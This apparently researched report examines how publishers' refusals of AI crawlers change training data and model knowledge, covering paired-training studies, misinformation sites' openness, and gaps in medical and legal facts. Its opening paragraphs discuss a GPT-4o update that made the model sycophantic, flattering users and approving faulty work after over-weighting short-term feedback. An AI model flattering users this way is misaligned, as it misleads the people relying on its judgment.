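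The episode is good evidence that user feedback can quickly change a model's behavior. The company that had the data reported this against its own interest. Several changes went in at once, so it is not a clean experiment, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, also attributes the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update does not mention enterprise data, so it does not support the idea that missing business feedback caused the sycophancy. Professionals might penalize flattery more than people who are chatting for fun, since an auditor whose assistant approves a faulty set of accounts will eventually regret it. But excluding business accounts was already the default before the update, which changed how much weight feedback received. OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring the older model, which required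 no new data from business customers.

It is also not clear that workplace feedback would have helped. People at work also like to hear that their plans are excellent, and an auditor may click thumbs up long before anyone finds the error in an answer. OpenAI's stated remedy was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which addresses when people judge an answer more than who they are. To find out whether missing business data matters, a developer would have to train two copies of a model with the same reward weights, one on feedback from personal accounts and the other on the same amount from consenting organizations. The developer would then compare how often each copy agrees with users who are wrong.

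## How selective removal changes a model, and what retraining shows

When websites refuse to let their text be used for training, they change a model's pretraining data, so their refusals affect the model earlier than user feedback does. A short formula gives the size of this change, and several research groups have trained models with and without restricted text to find out whether the change matters.

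### How far the mix can shift

Suppose some authors in a large collection hold a certain view. Let y be 1 for an author who holds it and 0 for one who doesn't, so that the average of y, written E[y], is the share of authors with the view. Let s be the chance that an author's text stays in the training data. Among the authors who remain, the share with the view will be about E[sy]/E[s], which is the expected number of remaining authors with the view divided by the expected number who remain. The covariance of s and y, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together, equals E[sy] − E[s]E[y]. Subtracting the true share from the share among those who remain therefore gives:

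```
E[sy]/E[s] − E[y]  =  (E[sy] − E[s]E[y]) / E[s]  =  Cov(s, y) / E[s]
```

Suppose 200 of 1,000 authors hold the view. If half of those 200 stay in the data, compared with 90 percent of the other 800, then 100 authors with the view and 720 without it remain. The view's share falls from 20 percent to 100/820, or 12.2 percent. The formula gives the same answer. The average chance of staying is 0.82, and the covariance is 0.10 − 0.82 × 0.20, or −0.064. Dividing −0.064 by 0.82 gives −0.078, a drop of 7.8 percentage points.

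The total amount of text removed only loosely limits such a shift. If 8 percent of the text is removed, a view that made up 20 percent of the original can end up as little as 13 percent of what remains, if its holders wrote all the removed text, or as much as 21.7 percent, if they wrote none of it. A view that made up 5 percent of the original can disappear under the same 8 percent loss.

The trait can be anything that varies between sources, such as whether a page is news. Averaging it over tokens gives more weight to authors who write more, which is better than weighting all authors equally because models learn from tokens.

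Refusals bias how common a trait is in the data only if the chance of removal is related to that trait. For example, the German hosting provider PixelX is on Lawenda's list of companies that opt their customers out by default. This would make those customers' views rarer in the data only if their views differed from those of other website owners.

### What weakens the effect and what strengthens it

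A fact that appears in many documents is unlikely to disappear from the training data. If each document has an 8 percent chance of removal, a fact in a single document has an 8 percent chance of disappearing. A fact in five documents on unrelated sites disappears only if all five are removed, which happens about three times in a million. The chance is much higher if the sites' owners tend to refuse consent together, as newspaper publishers often do. The most vulnerable facts are those found in few documents, such as the cleanup of a town's well that only one local newspaper reported.

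Copies that remain in the training data preserve facts better than they preserve the proportions of different views. In the example, the minority view still appears in 12 percent of the text, so a model trained on that text could probably explain the view if asked. It might offer the view less often without being asked.

Developers can correct proportions by giving some sources more weight. In the example, counting each remaining author with the view 2 times (1/0.5) and each of the others 1.11 times (1/0.9) restores the view's share to 20 percent. The developer has to know who holds the view and how likely each group was to leave. The method also assumes that authors who stayed write like those who left, and it can't help if everyone in a group left.

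Developers weight each source by how useful it seems. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model on each of their larger sources and gave more weight to the sources whose models did well. They assumed that their smallest sources were high quality and repeated them six times in a training run of one trillion tokens. But a model gains less from each further repetition of the same page.

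Post-training can also narrow the difference between models trained on different data. de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, compared Norwegian models trained with and without publishers' books and newspapers. The gap seemed to shrink after both were trained further on nearly 5,000 written instructions and answers.

### Two models that differ by 8 percent of their data

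*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on opt-outs. It introduced the term "data compliance gap" for the difference in performance between two otherwise identical models, one trained on all the crawled data and the other without the opted-out part. The gap varies with the test, the size of the models and the length of training.

Fan and colleagues began with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages drawn from Common Crawl. They checked each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025 and removed all documents from sites that blocked at least one of eleven AI-related crawlers, or blocked all crawlers. This removed 8 percent of the tokens, including text from pages that Common Crawl had collected years before their owners blocked crawlers.

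The sites that lost the most documents were mainly in news, science and technology, and health. Fan and colleagues sorted both versions of the collection by topic and format. News articles and science and technology pages had become somewhat rarer and personal blogs somewhat more common, but the mix had otherwise hardly changed. However, a category such as health could keep its share of the collection even if it lost its best sources.

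They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version, using 100 billion tokens for each. Both models saw the same amount of text, so the comparison isolates the effect of the changed mix. For a third model, they also removed every page from 1,158 listed news publishers, roughly another 4 percent of the tokens. They ran all three models on ten standard tests of general knowledge, reasoning and language. In Winogrande, which has its own column here, the model picks which of two nouns fits a sentence, so guessing gives about 50 percent.

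| Training data | Average of ten tests | Winogrande | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| With refused text | 42.5 | 52.2 | 41.4 |
| Without refused text | 42.8 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
| Without refused text or the listed news sites | 42.6 | 55.2 | 41.4 |

The model without refused text did slightly better on average, but only because of Winogrande; it did slightly worse on the other nine tests. (The third model's ten published scores average 42.75, slightly above the 42.6 that Fan and colleagues report.) Differences this small probably mean nothing. On a set of difficult science questions, the score fell by 1.3 points when the refused text was removed and rose by 2.3 points when news was removed too. There is no obvious reason why removing news would improve a model's science score, so these changes are more likely random variation between training runs.

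Some of the tests could hardly have detected a loss. CommonsenseQA questions have five answer choices, and all three models scored between 20.2 and 20.8 percent, about the same as guessing. The flat average is therefore good evidence that opt-outs did no large damage to general ability in small models, but weaker evidence that nothing was lost.

Fan and colleagues found some losses when they tested the models on Pinocchio, a collection of more specific factual questions in several categories. The model trained without refused text did noticeably worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on false claims written to mislead language models. The researchers suggest that many tables come from scientific and biomedical pages, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't confirm them because the researchers removed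 all kinds of refused text at once.

Removing the listed news sites from the training data did not lower scores on political claims or on facts that change over time, where news should help most. Fan and colleagues think the model learned the same facts from other sources.

### Copies of refused articles

Fan and colleagues checked whether text from sites that had opted out was still present elsewhere. They took documents from three of these sites and searched both versions of the collection for any run of 50 words or word pieces that also appeared in one of those documents.

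| Site | Documents with a match, full collection | Documents with a match, refused text removed |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

After the removal, matches with the New York Times were only about a quarter less common. Many of the remaining matches came from sites that had republished its articles. One blog, for example, had reposted an article about a quantum computing laboratory at Google.

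A match doesn't always mean that someone copied the refused site. Medical Xpress republishes press releases and agency reports that other sites also carry. Many of the Stack Exchange matches were quotations from elsewhere, including a passage from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" that a user had quoted in an answer. The percentages therefore overstate how much of each site's own writing survived, but they support the idea that widely reported news stays in the data after the original publisher leaves.

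Details that only one newspaper reported should be easier to lose. Fan and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in New York Times articles. The model trained with refused text got 28.9 percent right, the model trained without it 27.5 percent, and the model trained without any listed news site 27.3 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. They conclude that removing the text made the model lose specific knowledge. The scores support this only weakly, because with 1,000 questions each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, as large as the difference between the first two models. A model trained without refused text for most of its training, with the text added back at the end, scored only 26.9 percent.

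The models without refused text also reproduced the newspaper's sentences slightly less, which is one reason publishers refuse in the first place.

### Putting the refused text back

Training two models from scratch is expensive, so Fan and colleagues also used a cheaper approximation. They took a model trained without refused text and trained it on refused pages about one subject during the last stage of training, once after 90 billion tokens and once after 1.6 trillion. PubMedQA consists of questions based on biomedical research papers, and the Pinocchio column covers claims about public health and science.

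| Refused text added | PubMedQA, 100 billion tokens | PubMedQA, 1.7 trillion tokens | Pinocchio, 100 billion tokens | Pinocchio, 1.7 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 61.4 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| News | 57.2 | 61.2 | 41.3 | 44.7 |
| Medicine | 57.0 | 63.0 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
| Math and science | 56.6 | 61.6 | 41.6 | 45.6 |

After the longer training, adding back the medical pages raised the PubMedQA score from 61.4 to 63.0, while adding pages on other subjects changed it by at most 0.2 points. The medical pages also gave the best result on the Pinocchio questions. This is the clearest sign in the study that refused text contains something the remaining text lacks. After the shorter training, however, adding the medical pages back lowered the PubMedQA score slightly. Either the model had to learn the basics before it could use specialist text, or one of the two results is partly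 due to chance.

The news result is limited evidence about the value of news articles, because the training text may have included too little news to raise a score even if the articles were very useful. The refused medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the refused news sites about 1 billion. Fan and colleagues mixed each group into a collection of 4.5 trillion tokens in its natural proportion, so medicine would have made up about 0.2 percent of the text in the last stage and news about 0.02 percent.

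Longer training generally reduced the gaps on the Pinocchio questions. A model trained on more of the remaining web has more chances to find a missing fact on another site. The medical gain grew instead, perhaps because fewer sites repeat what specialist medical sites publish.

### How far the result reaches

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their main limitation is that models of this size hold little knowledge and give noisy scores. They also appear to have trained each model only once, so there is no way to tell how much two models would differ if they were trained on the same text in a different order.

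The gap understates the full effect of refusal because of what the starting collection, FineWeb-Edu, already left out. FineWeb-Edu favors educational pages, so both versions lacked much of what ordinary forums and shops publish. Both also lacked sites that had always barred Common Crawl's crawler, so the comparison measures only refusals that came after Common Crawl had collected the pages.

The tests all measured knowledge, reasoning and language. They would not show whether a model had become less candid about its own errors or less familiar with a minority's point of view. Detecting those changes would take experiments on conduct and opinion. A model's average score could also stay the same if it improved in one subject and got worse in another.

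The result covers refusals as of January 2025, and Fan and colleagues note that the gap could widen as more owners refuse. They recommend that developers respect robots.txt, partly because doing so reduced performance so little at that time.

### A larger loss in a smaller language

The Norwegian experiment by de la Rosa and colleagues suggests what could happen if far more of the good text became unavailable for training. Norway's government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, and rights holders let researchers use their work for the study. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on a smaller and a larger collection of text, using the same number of tokens for each model. The smaller collection had 40 billion words and excluded the books and newspapers that publishers control. The larger one had 82 billion words, about 26 billion of them from those books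 and newspapers.

The model trained with the publishers' text scored an average of 6.73 percent higher across 28 Norwegian tasks. To find out which material helped, the researchers continued training the weaker model on one type of text at a time. Newspapers raised its scores by 6.37 percent and nonfiction books by 3.22 percent, while fiction lowered them by 1.40 percent. Part of the gain from newspapers may come from the extra training itself, since the original model had none. That can't explain the whole gain, because the model given extra training on fiction trained for just as long and got worse.

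This seems to contradict Fan and colleagues' finding that news hardly matters. But they removed 4 percent of an English collection in which other sites repeat much of the news, while the Norwegian researchers added 9 billion words of newspapers in a language with relatively little text. The Norwegian researchers also kept the balance between languages fixed, so their larger collection contained more foreign-language text too. Comparing it with the smaller one therefore can't completely isolate the effect of publishers' text.

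The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers started with Mistral 7B, which had already been trained mostly on English. They suggest that the extra Norwegian text may add little once a model has trained on enough text, or that Mistral's undisclosed training data may already have included similar material. If the second explanation is right, a developer that builds on someone else's model could benefit from text whose owners refused consent, even if the developer never collected it.

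After the researchers shared their results, some rights holders asked to renegotiate the agreements that had allowed their newspapers into the smaller collection. The researchers removed about a billion words and trained new models for public release. These did about as well as the originals, so even in Norwegian, losing a few percent of the text had little visible effect.

### Obeying refusals at full scale

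*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) applied the same retroactive rule as Fan and colleagues to much larger models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The developers selected the million websites that supplied the most English text and the million that supplied the most text in other languages, then checked the robots.txt files that were still available in January 2025. If a site barred an AI crawler, they removed its pages from every crawl since 2013. The English text shrank by about 8 percent and the rest by about 4 percent.

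Apertus was the strongest fully open model on multilingual tests when it was released, and it matched or beat some models whose developers publish the weights but not the data. A developer can therefore honor refusals retroactively and still train a capable 70-billion-parameter model. But nobody trained a second Apertus with the refused text, so we don't know how removing that text affected the scores. The developers also removed personal information and the documents they rated most toxic, and they used Goldfish loss, a training method that skips some tokens so that the model doesn't memorize long passages. Any of these steps could have raised or lowered the scores.

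In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued training the original models on 2 to 4 trillion more tokens under the same opt-out rule, so their work is not an independent replication. The new models do better on nearly every test, but the developers also added new text sources and redesigned the post-training.

According to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Apertus 1.5 uses no licensed data and no conversations with users, so its performance doesn't depend on licensing the content that refusals removed. The summary also states that the developers reused their January 2025 list of robots.txt files, although the newest training text dates from April 2026. If a newspaper first refused in the summer of 2025, its older articles could still be in the data.

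The amount of data a developer removes depends far more on how it treats sites whose preferences are unknown than on how it treats known refusals. Xu and colleagues considered keeping only sites whose robots.txt files were on their list, which would have discarded roughly 96 percent of one large collection of web pages with images. They instead removed only the sites known to have refused, which took out about 2 percent, and kept the roughly 94 percent that came from sites whose preferences they had not looked up. They could not apply the opt-outs at all to collections that, like CommonPool, record only an image's own address.

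### Training only on openly licensed text

Some developers use only text that its owners have expressly released. Kandpal and colleagues collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, Wikipedia and computer code. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl archives for Creative Commons notices and checked the thousand largest sites by hand, because a notice may cover only a photograph on the page, not the text. They point out that owners who chose an open license may not have had AI training in mind.

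Training only on openly licensed text removes most of the web, so it changes the mix of data much more than only honoring refusals does. Kandpal and colleagues measured the effect by training otherwise identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. The model trained on openly licensed text did better on exam questions and school science than one trained on FineWeb, a general web collection. It did worse on three tests of everyday reasoning, such as choosing how to complete a household task or predicting what is likely to happen next in a scene.

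This pattern fits the contents of the openly licensed collection, which has a lot of scholarship but little text from personal blogs or tutorials, or about hobbies and sports, the topics that most affect one of the everyday tests. This is the clearest example of text selection changing a model's strengths, although the selection was based on licenses rather than refusals. Because the collections also differ in subject, age, format and amount of code, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the licenses themselves.

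The same team trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The one trained on a trillion tokens beat older models with similar computing budgets on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at programming but had the same weakness in everyday reasoning. To train the other on two trillion tokens, the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, which probably hurt its performance.

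Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) reported less favorable results for openly licensed data in *open-sci-ref-0.02*. They trained models of four sizes on nine collections with a single training recipe. At every size, models trained on the Comma collection or the English part of Common Corpus, another openly licensed collection, scored below those trained on any of the curated collections with mixed or unspecified licenses. The team trained these models on 300 billion tokens, about ten times as many as in the small comparison by Kandpal and colleagues, and the two teams used different tests.

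A third permissive collection did much better. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes 211 billion tokens of text chosen to keep copyright risk low, including many worked problems, instructions and synthetic examples. In tests by Nezhurina and colleagues, the largest model trained on it came close to one trained on FineWeb-Edu. It caught up mostly on two tests where practice with instructions and reasoning helps. On the other nine, the FineWeb-Edu model led by 0.64 to 0.59. A developer can therefore make up for missing web text on some tests by adding material that resembles the test questions, so a single average can be misleading. The choice of material matters so much that a collection's permissions are a poor guide to how well a model trained on it will do.

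### Whether larger models would lose more

Results from small models may not hold for large ones. The smallest model that Nezhurina and colleagues trained on MixtureVitae ranked near the bottom of the nine, while the largest ranked near the middle. Similarly, a difference that does not show up at 1.5 billion parameters could appear at 70 billion.

Research on quality filters, the programs that developers use to discard poor text, suggests that removing text may harm large models more than small ones. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than without one. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample, given enough training. Larger models even learned something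 from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, so they may be able to use text that small models can't.

These filters are only loosely comparable to refusals. They removed between half and 98 percent of the sample, and the models were trained on the remaining text many times, so extra text would have helped them more than it would help a developer with trillions of tokens. Larger models also memorize more readily, so they may need only one surviving copy of a fact where a small model needs several. Size might therefore protect a model against the loss of widely copied news while making the loss of rare specialist text more noticeable.

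No study published in 2026 appears to have repeated Fan and colleagues' paired comparison with larger models. Cost is more of an obstacle for universities than for AI companies. Each of the two Norwegian models trained from scratch took about 50,000 hours on AI chips, which would cost about $100,000 at two dollars an hour.

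## Whether reliable sources on health, law and news go missing

Even if publishers' refusals barely change a model's average scores, training data could lose the sources that most need to be accurate. A common worry is that careful publishers refuse AI crawlers while unreliable sites allow them, so models learn from worse text. Researchers have tested this mainly on news sites.

### Which news sites refuse

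*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an organization that rates news outlets' accuracy and political leaning. The reputable sites had high ratings for accuracy and credibility and at most a mild political slant, while the misinformation sites had low accuracy and credibility ratings.

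Among sites with a working robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones completely barred at least one of 63 AI crawlers and fetchers, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. More than a quarter of the misinformation sites still online had no such file. If sites without a file are counted as open, the rates are about 58 and 7 percent.

The gap between reputable and misinformation sites opened quickly. Archived robots.txt files from six dates show that the share of reputable sites with a ban rose from 23 percent in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, to 50 percent in January 2024 and nearly 60 percent in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose from 4.6 to 9.2 percent. Some reputable publishers follow news about AI crawlers closely. In July 2024, a month after press reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 sites that had given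 it partial access banned it completely.

Blocking at the server shows a different pattern from robots.txt. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8 percent of the reputable sites and 25.6 percent of the misinformation sites blocked the request. Under another Anthropic name, 18.0 percent of the reputable sites and 10.2 percent of the misinformation sites did. Of the 56 misinformation sites that blocked both names, only one also barred them in robots.txt, so many of these blocks may come from general security settings. They would still keep a crawler out, so the robots.txt figures probably overstate how open misinformation sites are.

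Popularity explains part of the gap, since popular sites refuse more often and reputable news sites tend to be more popular. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues argue that popularity isn't the whole explanation, because the reputable and misinformation sites that refuse have different popularity rankings beyond roughly the top 10,000. But that comparison doesn't control for popularity. Four of the 14 misinformation sites they could check within the top 10,000 barred an AI crawler, a much higher rate than among misinformation sites in general.

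A fairer comparison would use only popular sites. In *AI Chatbots Are Blocked by 67% of Top News Sites*, Brewster, Fishman and Glick (2024) examined the 500 news sites with the most reader engagement. They used ratings from their employer, NewsGuard, which sells its data to AI companies. Of the 414 high-quality sites, 67 percent barred at least one of seven AI crawlers, compared with 9 percent of the 23 low-quality sites. The gap is large, but the 9 percent represents only two sites, one of which was MSNBC.

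*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found a similar pattern for GPTBot alone. The crawler was disallowed by 55.4 percent of outlets with high ratings for factual reporting, 8.4 percent of those with mixed ratings and 3.7 percent of those with low ratings. This study also used MBFC's ratings, which focus on English-language outlets and involve human judgment, so its result does not independently confirm which sites are reliable.

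The difference has an obvious commercial cause. A newspaper that pays reporters needs readers to visit its site, whereas a propaganda site benefits whenever anyone repeats its claims. In Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, the Telegraph's search director says publishers block AI bots because "there's almost no value exchange".

### What would happen to a ten-to-one lead

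Suppose a collection has ten words from reputable news sites for every word from misinformation sites. If refusals removed 60.0 percent of the reputable text and 9.1 percent of the misinformation, the ratio would fall to about 4.4 to 1, and misinformation's share of the news text would rise from 9 to almost 19 percent.

The rates are shares of websites, but the ratio depends on the amount of text. Large publishers supply more text than small ones and refuse more often, so the loss of reputable text could exceed 60 percent. However, the 60 percent includes every site that bars at least one of the 63 crawlers, and no developer runs all of them. With the rates for GPTBot alone, 52.5 and 4.8 percent, the ratio would be about 5 to 1.

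The example also assumes that developers obey every refusal and have no other source of text. The main training crawlers obey robots.txt, but developers still get reputable text from older archives, reprints and licensing deals. The Swiss model Apertus comes closest to the example, because its developers applied refusals retroactively to old crawls and licensed no text.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that outlets rated highly for factual reporting supplied 0.46 percent of the tokens in the 2020 portion of FineWeb, a large text collection drawn from Common Crawl, and 0.26 percent in the 2025 portion, a fall of more than 40 percent. The departure of reputable outlets could explain the fall, but so could other changes in the web or in Common Crawl's choice of pages. Both shares are so small that a developer who cares about news would have to give it extra weight even if no outlet refused consent.

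### Health, law and finance

No similar comparison of reliable and unreliable sites appears to exist for medicine, law or finance. Much of the best material in these fields is either public or was never on the open web, so refusals affect only part of it.

| Field | Usually open | Often restricted by its publisher | Never on the open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Public agencies' advice, official drug labels, open-access journals, research abstracts | Subscription journals | Patient records, paywalled clinical guidelines and reference works |
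| Law | Legislation, court opinions | Law firms' commentary | Subscription databases' case summaries, client files |
| Finance | Company filings, central bank reports | Banks' websites, financial newspapers | Customer records, paid market data and analysis |

The boundaries are not exact. Some clinical guidelines are free to read, including those of the American Heart Association. Individual court opinions may be public while a convenient, searchable collection of them requires a subscription.

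*The Current State of Data Scraping on the Web* (2025), by the website security company ImmuniWeb, is the broadest audit of professional publishers. It reports that 74 percent of 34 top academic journals block AI bots, as do 73 percent of 37 research databases, 64 percent of 186 leading American law firms and 43 percent of 329 leading banks. These figures include sites whose general security software stops unfamiliar bots, so they are a better measure of access than of opinions about AI. About 8 of the 25 journals that block bots also name GPTBot in robots.txt, as do about 13 of the 119 law firms that block them.

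Medical publishers also reserve their rights in written notices. Elsevier and Wiley, two of the largest academic publishers, had changed their website notices by early 2024 to reserve the rights to text mining and AI training, according to SPARC's *All TDM & AI Rights Reserved?* (2024). Some developers can still use reserved text, since Wiley has sold training licenses. Owners of ordinary healthcare sites seem less concerned. In Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), only 14 of 100 healthcare sites mentioned AI crawlers in robots.txt.

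A model trained without subscription journals would therefore still have plenty of medical text, including abstracts and patient information, but less of the detail in full articles, such as how a trial chose its patients or why some dropped out. That may be why Fan and colleagues saw the clearest gain when they added back refused medical pages.

Crawlers may be unable to reach legal text even when it is publicly owned. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, found that 42 percent of law and government sites block AI bots, a higher rate than for news sites. The law and government category combines private firms with public bodies, so the figure doesn't show how many courts or legislatures block them.

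In law, the more important loss may be expert explanation. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, sells access to court opinions along with headnotes, which summarize the points of law each opinion decides. The opinions are public, but Westlaw owns the headnotes. According to Ropes & Gray's *Does Training an AI Model Using Copyrighted Works Infringe the Owners' Copyright?* (2025), the startup Ross asked for a license to train its legal search tool on Westlaw's material, and Thomson Reuters refused. Ross then obtained legal questions with good and bad answers from another company. A developer without such summaries still has the opinions, but its model must work out which passages in these long texts matter.

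A company that pays for legal data may still lack permission to train AI on it. The legal data company Fastcase is in a dispute with Alexi, which uses AI to write legal research memos. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) explains that the case depends partly on whether training falls within the "internal research purposes" that Alexi's license allows. The parties signed the license before most people had heard of generative AI.

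There is even less evidence for finance. Fewer than a dozen of the 329 banks in ImmuniWeb's audit both block bots and name GPTBot. A bank's website mostly describes its own products, so losing it probably harms a model less than losing a financial newspaper that investigates the bank.

### Whether models lack the missing facts

If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice, the model may never have learned the right answer, or the chatbot may have searched the web and found a bad page. A website that refuses a training crawler can cause only the first failure. To study that failure, researchers have to question the model with web search turned off.

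Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, compared how often Wikipedia articles and research abstracts name the diseases that 574 drugs treat and how often they name the drugs' contraindications, the conditions that make a drug dangerous. For instance, ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic, can worsen muscle weakness in people with myasthenia gravis. The texts named 29 percent of the sampled uses but only 16 percent of the contraindications. The researchers compared facts about the same drug, so longer articles about famous drugs do not explain the difference.

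Models from the Qwen2.5 family had the same weakness. From the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (14 billion), accuracy rose by 18.3 percentage points on uses but only 5.0 points on contraindications, where it stayed close to guessing. When the researchers supplied a passage that stated the answer, the models used both kinds of fact equally well. This suggests that the models could use safety facts but lacked them.

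The study does not show that refusals cause the gap. Wikipedia is open to crawlers, and the official American drug labels, which cover uses and contraindications about equally, are free to download. Rayeed and colleagues did not inspect the models' training data. Their result supports the narrower claim that a model may still lack a fact that writers seldom mention, even as it gets larger. Refusals could have the same effect if they made such facts rarer in training data.

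Larger models show a related pattern. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested GPT-5 on the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. Without source text, it answered 59.1 percent of questions correctly for the least-cited reviews and 79.1 percent for the most-cited ones. It did not consistently do better on older reviews, so age alone does not explain the pattern. Widely cited findings probably appear in more documents, which gives a model more chances to learn them.

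The researchers then retested GPT-5 on questions it had answered incorrectly. Given the abstract of the right review, it answered 79 percent correctly. Given up to three related abstracts but not the review itself, it answered 23 percent correctly, and with random abstracts it answered 10 percent correctly. Retrieval can therefore make up for most gaps in training if it finds the right document, but related documents help much less. If a journal refuses both training and retrieval, a model's error could go uncorrected. The exact percentages are less certain because another model wrote the questions and answers, and a manual check of 100 found that 14 were not fully consistent with their sources.

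For news, the closest evidence concerns fact-checks. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* examined four leading models' responses to 63 fabrications from state influence operations. The models correctly rejected 93 percent of those that a certified fact-checking organization had debunked, compared with 76 percent of the others. Their answers also used similar vocabulary to fact-checks published before their training ended, which suggests they learned it in training. The comparison can't isolate the effect of fact-checks, since fact-checkers tend to choose claims that other journalists also cover. Still, if a fact-checker's refusal kept its articles out of training, models might reject fewer of the fabrications it had debunked.

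Standard tests of recall may miss these losses because of how they are built. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a set of factual questions for measuring what a model knows without searching. At one step, its creators cut the list from 2,664 questions to 1,855 (a 30.4 percent reduction) by removing questions whose reference pages came from publishers that had used AI controls offered by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. They did this out of respect for the publishers and because the answers to such niche questions may appear on very few websites. A model that had lost only the facts covered by the removed questions could therefore still get a perfect score.

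### When the search goes wrong

Chatbots that search the web can also run into "data voids", topics on which credible information is so scarce that a search mostly returns poor sources. In April 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots with questions based on Russian disinformation. Only 5 percent of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent referred to the pro-Kremlin Pravda network of websites. Nearly all of the answers that referred to Pravda were to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that missing coverage was a more likely cause than deliberate contamination of the training data, although they used only 13 questions and could not rule out other explanations.

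A newer test found more errors, but chatbots still correctly debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the test, in which NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran in July 2026. The chatbots left the stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, and AI summaries on search pages did worse than either. All the stories had first appeared since December 2025, so the chatbots probably relied mainly on what they found online.

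NPR also reports that Claude's unsuccessful answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones. Morgan Wack, who researches political persuasion, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Neither finding shows that publishers' refusals caused the scarcity, since a local story may have no credible coverage simply because no reporter went to the area.

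There is little evidence that blocking a crawler predictably changes a chatbot's answers. Columbia Journalism Review expected chatbots to answer questions about publishers that allowed their crawlers and decline questions about publishers that blocked them, but the chatbots did not behave that way. An error about a blocked newspaper's article may come from poor searching or inaccurate quotation, which can also cause errors about newspapers that block no crawlers.

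Medical research provides the clearest example of restrictions limiting retrieval. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) notes that many tools for answering scientific questions read only abstracts because publishers' licenses bar them from using full articles. DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose by 4.8 percent when the researchers supplied the full text. Weaker models often did worse with full articles, apparently because they struggled with the length, so access becomes more valuable as models improve.

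Many alarming results about chatbots' health advice don't show what caused the bad answers. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports that experts judged 49.6 percent of five chatbots' answers problematic, and 19.6 percent highly problematic. The researchers tested the chatbots in February 2025 on topics chosen because they attract misinformation. Since the researchers did not compare answers with and without better sources, the problems could equally come from bad training data, bad searches or a tendency to agree with the user.

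### What can offset the loss

Developers can filter the text their crawlers collect, which can reduce the influence of false stories but can't replace the true ones that have gone missing. Suppose refusals have cut the ratio of reputable text to misinformation from 10 to 1 to 4.4 to 1, and a quality filter then removes 80 percent of the misinformation and mistakenly removes 10 percent of the reputable text. The ratio rises to almost 20 to 1, about twice what it was before anyone refused, but only 36 percent of the original reputable text remains.

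The available data suggest that filters still find plenty of useful text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored samples of FineWeb with the model its creators use to select educational pages. The share of text good enough to select rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent afterward, even though more educational sites were refusing consent. This is strong evidence against a general decline in quality but weaker evidence about accuracy, because a clearly written page can score high and still be wrong, and a short news report can be accurate without being educational.

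Licenses restore good sources for only some developers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde admitted OpenAI's crawlers while barring other companies'. If reliable text matters as much as critics of opt-outs believe, the models most at risk are those of developers who obey publishers' refusals and can't afford licenses.

Companies can also correct a chatbot after training. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* reports that the leading chatbots repeated false Russian claims in 20 percent of answers, while a model given NewsGuard's debunkings repeated none. NewsGuard was testing its own product, and the method works only for falsehoods that someone has already investigated. It still depends on reliable reporting, but at retrieval instead of in training.

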